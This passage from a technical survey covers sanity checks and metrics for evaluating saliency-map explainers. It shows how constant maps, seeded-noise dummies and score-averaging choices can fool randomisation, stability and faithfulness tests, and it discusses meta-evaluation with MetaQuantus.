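Binder and colleagues also questioned whether a faithful map ought to change completely. If a network's early layers filter out the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should get a low score whether the later layers are trained or random.

Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. By Binder and colleagues' bound, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is about 3%.

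Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have connections that carry the signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. The explanation maps barely changed, which was appropriate because the network's output was still similar.

Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation test also conflicts with faithfulness tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient map and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order on the randomisation test. But Guided Backpropagation could have done well by finding edges, since an edge map beat the gradient map in one of the masking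 tests described earlier.

They conclude that researchers should use randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank the methods that pass. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applies this approach to a different kind of explanation, the reading of individual neurons. It prescribes nine checks, two of which compare the reading with what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce alone. If either fails, nobody should interpret the neurons. The other seven only describe the limits within which the reading holds.

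Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, traced some failures to the choice of images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so the correct map could be much the same before and after training. They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Guided Backpropagation gave positive scores to both halves for an untrained network, but only to the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient map did the same, so both methods passed.

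Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example pictures. It also doesn't contradict the results of Sixt and colleagues, who randomised the network from the last layer down. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with completely random ones, so the early layers differed too. A method can ignore the last layer and still reflect what the early layers have learned.

### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to keep the weight test while removing its preference for noise. Their smoothed version applies SmoothGrad's averaging to both maps before comparing them:

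smoothed score = similarity(average map from the original model, average map from the randomised model)

They recommend 50 noisy copies, and they randomised the layers from the bottom up, which removes the strong early signals first. Smoothing made the gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, but it didn't close the gap between methods. The largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only about a tenth of the gap, or 50 copies remove only part of the noise.

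The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps at all. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy H, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins:

H = −(sum over the bins of p · log p), where p is the share of values in a bin

efficient score = (H after randomising all weights − H before) / H before

If the values split evenly between two bins before and among four afterwards, the entropy doubles and the score is 1. A higher score is better, on the theory that an untrained network should produce a less orderly map. A constant map with a pattern scores 0. If the map is uniform, the score is undefined, because all the values fall in one bin and the formula becomes 0 / 0.

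Random maps generated afresh each time should also score about 0, because they are equally disordered both times. They usually ranked lower on this version than on the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each scored slightly below them in some settings. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing one of the best-known results of the original test.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test was when they disturbed the images or the weights, with 1 as a perfect score. The new versions came first in all 16 comparisons, the efficient one in nine and the smoothed one in seven. However, no version scored above 0.74, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Every real method they tested produced maps that changed to some degree when the weights did, so all of them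 pass if passing only requires the map to depend on the model.

### Rewarding stability and change together

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, combined the two demands in a single score. They compared maps using SSIM and sorted the comparisons by whether the model's prediction had changed:

consistency = the average similarity of the maps when the prediction stays the same

sensitivity = the average of (1 − similarity) when the prediction changes

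COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity) × 100%

They altered the colours, brightness or sharpness of an image, or moved, rotated or flipped it. After a move, they shifted the map back before comparing, which avoids the alignment problem in FASS. For sensitivity, they also compared the finished model with copies saved during its training. Someone might really use these copies, unlike a network with random layers on top of trained ones.

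Daroya and colleagues tested seven explainers on eight models and five image collections. Grad-CAM had the highest overall COSE, at 64.66%, and came first in 65% of the settings. BlurIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that blurs the image instead of darkening it, followed with 63.23%, and Grad-CAM++ was last with 54.59%. Grad-CAM did poorly on photographs of similar bird species. With one ResNet-50, it scored 44.01% on them, compared with 60.05% for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM's broad highlights, which vary too little to reflect small differences between birds.

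Like ADCC, COSE is a harmonic mean, so a score of 0 on either part makes the whole score 0. A uniform map scores 0 because it has no sensitivity, and fresh noise scores close to 0 because it has almost no consistency. A patterned constant map scores above 0 because, when the image is moved, the test shifts the map back and it no longer matches the original. Suppose the similarity between the two is 0.4, and moves account for half of the comparisons where the prediction stays the same and a third of those where it changes. The map's consistency would then be 0.7, its sensitivity 0.2 and its COSE 31%. The lowest score Daroya and colleagues report for a real explainer is 40.30%.

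Another way to vary the model is to retrain it on different data. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues proposed the scores MeGe and ReCo. Daroya and colleagues describe this work as comparing networks trained on an image with networks that were only tested on it. The maps for that image should agree. As with repeatability in the chest X-ray study, agreement alone can't detect a constant map.

### Noise seeded by the model

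A map can pass both a stability test and a randomisation test and still be uninformative. For example, an explainer could use the model's weights and the class being explained to seed a random-number generator that fills in the map. It would pass both tests because the same weights and class always produce the same noise, while changing any weight produces unrelated noise.

For a given class, this map is the same for every image, so it is perfectly stable. But it changes completely when someone randomises one layer, trains on shuffled labels or asks about another class. Its SSIM with the original would be about 0.0002, the value Adebayo and colleagues measured for unrelated noise maps. It would therefore look more sensitive to the model than almost any real method, even though it contains no information about which pixels mattered.

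A map fixed for each class would also do well on COSE if the class to explain is the one the model predicts. The map changes completely whenever the prediction does, so its sensitivity is about 1. When the prediction stays the same, the map is consistent under changes of colour or brightness but not when the image is moved. If half of the comparisons involve moves, its consistency is 0.5 and its COSE is 67%, higher than Grad-CAM's overall score.

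Researchers can detect the seeded-noise explainer by comparing images of the same class that the model treats differently. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, the espresso is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the correct map has to change with its position, but the seeded noise is the same for both.

Requiring different maps is not enough, because the explainer can also add the image's average brightness, rounded to the nearest 10, to the seed for its noise. Most pairs of different photographs then get different maps. But if random noise moves every pixel of a 224 × 224 grey image up or down by 8, the average typically shifts by only 0.04. About one altered copy in 350 would cross a rounding boundary and get a new map, so the explainer remains almost perfectly stable.

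| Test | Centred blob | Fresh noise | Noise seeded by weights and class | The same, also seeded by brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered image, same map | passes | fails | passes | nearly always passes |
| Random weights, different map | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Another class, different map | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Different image, different map | fails | passes | fails | usually passes |
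| Retrained network, similar map | passes | fails | fails | fails |

Retraining exposes both kinds of seeded noise because the new weights change the seed. But the explainer could seed the noise with only the predicted class and the brightness. Two networks that predict the same class for an image would then get the same map, and randomizing the weights would still change the map whenever it changed the prediction.

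All these tests check only whether the map changed, and a random-number generator can be set to change or repeat its output whenever a test requires it. The paired photographs allow a stricter test because their correct maps are known. If the espresso cup moves from left to right, noise seeded by the image's brightness may change too, but its highest scores would land on the cup only by chance.

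## Combining scores and reporting dummy methods

Researchers who grade explainers on several properties must combine the scores into a ranking or leave readers to do it. Constant maps fail randomisation tests and do badly on some faithfulness scores, but they can still rank well if a perfect stability score can make up for those failures.

### Averages that a constant map can win

The scores in this table are invented for illustration. Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

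| Explainer | Stability | Faithfulness | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant map | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Real explainer A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.474 |
| A, heavily smoothed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.178 |
| Real explainer B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The constant map has the highest average even though its faithfulness is 0. The harmonic mean, which ADCC and COSE use, puts it last. A geometric mean (the square root of the product) would also give it 0.

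Neither mean keeps the constant map below A if the map gets enough credit for faithfulness. With perfect stability and a faithfulness of q, the map's harmonic mean is 2q / (1 + q), which is higher than A's 0.474 once q exceeds 0.31. With the geometric mean, the map overtakes A once q exceeds 0.225. A constant map showing a centred blob could plausibly score that high on photographs.

The zero point of the faithfulness scale also affects the ranking. Some faithfulness scores run from −1 to 1, including the Faithfulness Estimate that Pereira and colleagues used. The obvious conversion, (score + 1) / 2, turns an uninformative 0 into 0.5. If the faithfulness values in the table were on that scale, converting them would raise the constant map's harmonic mean to 0.667 and A's only to 0.563, so the constant map would rank above A.

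Sensitivity has no upper limit, so it needs converting too. One method gives the best explainer 1, the worst 0 and the others values in proportion. Suppose three real explainers have max-sensitivities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which become stabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If a constant map is added, its sensitivity of 0 becomes a stability of 1, and the real explainers' stabilities fall to 0.2, 0.1 and 0. This can change the ranking when stability is averaged with faithfulness. If the first explainer has a faithfulness of 0.4 and the second 0.6, the first has the higher average without the constant map (0.70 against 0.55), but the second does with it (0.35 against 0.30). Researchers can avoid this change by fixing the scale before they add any dummies.

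Averaging ranks avoids the scaling problem, but the result can then depend on which metrics are chosen. Pereira and colleagues used five metrics: two faithfulness metrics, average sensitivity, max-sensitivity, and an entropy-based complexity score, which is lowest when a map gives all its weight to one feature. A constant map that always picks the same single feature would score 0, the best possible value, on the last three. Against their three explainers (LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation), its average rank would be 2.2 even if it came last on both faithfulness metrics, while the real explainers would average 2.6. Pereira and colleagues entered no dummy method, so these ranks are hypothetical, but they show that an empty map can rank well when most of the metrics favour it.

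The same imbalance arises when a researcher builds maps to minimise a weighted sum of penalties. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* defines penalties for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and smoothness. Smoothness here means that similar features of one input get similar scores. An all-zero map incurs only the faithfulness penalty.

Putting more weight on complexity can make the maps empty, whereas more weight on robustness gradually makes them more similar. Suppose the sum is the squared distance from the gradient map plus λ times the total of the absolute scores. The map that minimizes this sum is the gradient map with every entry moved towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. The gradient map (2, 1) becomes (1, 0) at λ = 2 and (0, 0) at λ = 4. Once λ is at least twice the largest absolute gradient entry in the dataset, the explainer returns the same empty map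 for every input.

### Requiring faithfulness first

Subhash and colleagues recommend discarding every explainer below a required level of faithfulness and picking the most stable of the rest. They point out that a strict limit on the local Lipschitz estimate makes a map insensitive to all small changes in the input, including those that change the prediction. With a faithfulness threshold of 0.3, only A and B remain in the table, and A is the more stable. OptiLIME applies the same idea by searching for the widest kernel that still fits well enough.

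The result depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the heavily smoothed version of A would win. The amount by which faithfulness exceeds the threshold also has no effect on the result, so with a threshold of 0.3, an explainer with a faithfulness of 0.31 and a stability of 0.46 would beat A.

Robustness may matter more than faithfulness for some tasks. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* cites user studies in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model for compliance, while robust ones helped them answer "what if" questions about changed inputs. For those questions, a map that follows the model's overall trend can be more useful than one that describes a single point exactly. The faithfulness threshold could then be lower, but it still has to exclude maps that contain no trend.

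*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) questions whether robustness and faithfulness conflict much. It argues that several interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist if nobody requires robustness, and that robust interpretations should help researchers uncover faithful ones. Robustness is a reasonable way to choose among explanations already known to be informative, but it can't replace the threshold, because a constant map is robust too.

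### Keeping both scores

Another option is to plot stability against faithfulness instead of combining them. One explainer dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. In the table, A dominates B, so B can be dropped. The other three explainers remain, including the constant map.

An empty map is perfectly stable, so only another perfectly stable explainer can dominate it. Mean attribution does so on temporal stability and usefulness in the benchmark by Sengupta and colleagues. Plotting an average map instead of an empty one is more informative, because the most stable end of the plot then shows how much a map can convey without responding to the input.

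Subhash and colleagues mention a proposal to judge explanations along a whole curve, from the most faithful to the least complex. Researchers could do the same for stability by running an explainer at several settings. However, *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* reports that changing the settings of SmoothGrad or LIME doesn't consistently exchange one property for another, so the results may not form a clear curve. A plot also doesn't determine which explanation is best, so readers have to decide how much faithfulness they would give up for stability.

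### Margins over a dummy

Subtracting a fixed map's score helps with localisation, but in stability tests it gives every other explainer a margin of zero or less. Explainer A's margin would be −0.55. Subtracting the score of random noise gives positive margins but still ranks the constant map first.

The subtraction does work for faithfulness, where D is the score of the best dummy:

adjusted faithfulness = (faithfulness − D) / (1 − D), or 0 if that is negative

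Suppose the constant map in the table is a centred blob with a faithfulness of 0.32. Its harmonic mean is 0.485, which is higher than A's. After the adjustment, the blob's faithfulness is 0 and A's is 0.26, so their harmonic means are 0 and 0.33.

The adjustment depends on the choice of dummy, and a blob of another size might have scored higher. A stricter reference is the average of the explainer's own maps over the whole dataset. If that average map is nearly as faithful as the individual maps, the differences between the individual maps add little faithfulness.

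### Which dummy fails which test

A constant map isn't enough to check a whole evaluation, since other dummies pass the tests that it fails. The table lists the expected results for four of them. The class-average map is the average of a real explainer's maps for all images of the predicted class.

| Test | Constant map | Fresh random noise | Edge detector | Class-average map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
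| Stability | Passes: never changes | Fails: changes on every run | Depends on the score: noise adds edges, but only in proportion to its size | Passes until the predicted class changes |
| Removing pixels | Depends on the pattern: a bright centre often covers the object | Should fail, though damaged images can mislead the network | Can pass if one object supplies most of the edges | Can pass if objects of a class share a position |
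| Localisation | Passes if objects are usually where the map is bright | Fails: hits objects only by chance | Can pass on plain backgrounds | Passes if objects of a class share a position |
| Low complexity | Passes if it marks few pixels | Fails: spreads its score everywhere | Depends on how busy the picture is | Usually fails: averaging spreads the score |
| Scrambled weights | Fails: ignores the model | Passes: always changes | Fails: ignores the model | Passes if someone recomputes the averages |
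| Switched class | Fails: ignores the class | Passes: always changes | Fails: ignores the class | Passes: each class has its own map |
| Paired photographs with a known answer | Fails: marks the same place every time | Fails: marks no particular place | Fails: outlines both halves | Fails: averages both positions |

Only the paired-photograph test rejects all four dummy methods, and it requires a specially built task. In an ordinary evaluation, the constant map and random noise are a useful pair, because on the stability test and both randomisation tests, one passes where the other fails. The class-average map is the hardest of the four to beat. An explainer that can't beat it may give the user little information beyond the predicted class.

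### Testing the metrics themselves

A dummy can show that a metric gives empty maps good scores, but a metric can also be unreliable on real ones. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus to check for this. It tests whether a metric's scores stay the same after a harmless change and move after a destructive one, because without correct maps there is no way to test whether the metric measures the right thing.

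They call a change minor if the model still predicts the same class and disruptive if it doesn't. One test adds noise to the image, for example up to 0.001 in either direction for a minor change and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. The other multiplies every weight in the network by a random number centred on 1, with a spread of 0.001 or 2. Each test gives four results between 0 and 1:

N1 = the average p-value from comparing a metric's scores before and after a minor change

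N2 = the share of explainers' ranks that stay the same after a minor change

D1 = 1 − the average p-value from comparing the scores before and after a disruptive change

D2 = the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive change

meta-consistency = (N1 + N2 + D1 + D2) / 4

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and are high when the two sets of scores look alike and low when they differ. N1 and N2 measure what Hedström and colleagues call noise resilience, and D1 and D2 measure what they call adversary reactivity.

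They tested ten metrics, two from each of five families. The stability and randomisation families did best overall. These are the results for the two stability metrics, averaged over the image test and the weight test:

| Images | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.610 | 0.615 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.649 | 0.741 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.639 | 0.710 |
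| Digits on photographs | 0.637 | 0.697 |

The Lipschitz estimate does better on all four datasets, though the difference on ImageNet is far smaller than the margin of error. Stassin and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity because the Lipschitz estimate ranked an edge detector too high. Both studies can be right, since Stassin and colleagues examined how a metric ranks dummy methods, while the other study measured how consistently it behaves with real explainers.

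On every collection, one of the two tests of Max-sensitivity gave a D1 of at least 0.992 but a D2 of no more than 0.080. The scores changed markedly after the disruption, but mostly in the wrong direction, so the maps looked more stable than before. On ImageNet, sensitivity rose in only 2.3% of cases.

One possible cause is that Hedström and colleagues' formula for max-sensitivity divides the change in the map by the norm of the image, so noise that makes the image brighter lowers the score even if the map changes just as much. Scrambled weights could also lower the score if the damaged network hardly responds to its input. Dividing by the image norm may also explain the near-zero scores of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' random maps.

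MetaQuantus can also score a constant dummy above a real metric. To check the tool, Hedström and colleagues entered a dummy metric that returns the same scores whatever the image, model or explainer. As intended, its N1 and N2 were 1 and its D1 and D2 were 0, which gives it a meta-consistency of 0.5. Faithfulness Correlation, a real metric, scored 0.480 on ImageNet.

The pointing game had exactly the same four results as the dummy in one of its tests on the handwritten digits, and again on the clothing images. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the boxes that mark the objects, which cover about 35% of those images on average. When the box is large, a map can score well regardless of its quality. The pointing game's average rose from 0.586 on plain digits to 0.687 on digits over photographs, where the boxes cover 25%.

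A harmonic mean of the four results would give the dummy metric a score of 0. It would also reduce max-sensitivity's weaker ImageNet result from 0.600 to 0.084. That may be too harsh, because Hedström and colleagues don't expect even good metrics to reach a D2 close to 1 in practice.

Their results also complicate the advice to require faithfulness first. On ImageNet they compared three explainers, so ranks assigned at random would match one time in three. Faithfulness Correlation's ranks matched 34% and 33% of the time after minor changes, which is no better than chance, while pixel flipping's matched about 71% of the time. These rankings are for single images, and an average over many images could be steadier. But a researcher who sets a threshold for each image could accept or reject explainers almost at random.

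The experiments used only real explainers, so a metric could get a good meta-consistency score and still rank a constant map first. Including a constant map would not settle whether it would. The map would keep the same rank after every minor change, which would improve a stability metric's N2, but its sensitivity would stay at 0 after a disruptive change, which would worsen D2. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid.

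### What recent benchmarks report

Benchmarks published in 2026 differ in how they handle constant maps. Sengupta and colleagues included a constant explainer, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar warned that identical but wrong maps would score well. Pereira and colleagues tested only real explainers. They also left out randomisation tests, which they consider more useful for deep networks than for the tabular models in their study, so only their two faithfulness metrics guarded against a constant map.

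Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 explainers across eight datasets and four document-reading models, and also checked the 17 metrics they used for faithfulness and complexity. Several of the metrics agreed with each other moderately or strongly, but monotonicity and one version of infidelity gave unreliable results. Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity as the companion to max-sensitivity, so anyone who relies on that pair should check that infidelity gives a constant map a poor score on their data. Agreement between two other metrics would not be enough, since both might give the same dummy a good score.

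Catalogues of metrics can also lead users to choose constant maps. The one published by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has an entry on how much an explainer's maps change with its settings. It describes choosing a setting by adjusting it step by step until the maps stabilize. With SmoothGrad, they may stabilize because they have stopped depending on the input, a risk the entry doesn't mention. For x + sin x at x = 0, raising the noise from 1 to 2 changes the map by 0.47, while raising it from 3 to 4 changes it by only 0.01.

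Adding a constant map to a benchmark takes little work. According to Pereira and colleagues, Quantus and Captum can evaluate any explanation that comes as a list or grid of feature scores, so a researcher can pass in a fixed one. Its stability is known in advance, so the researcher only has to compute scores for the other properties.
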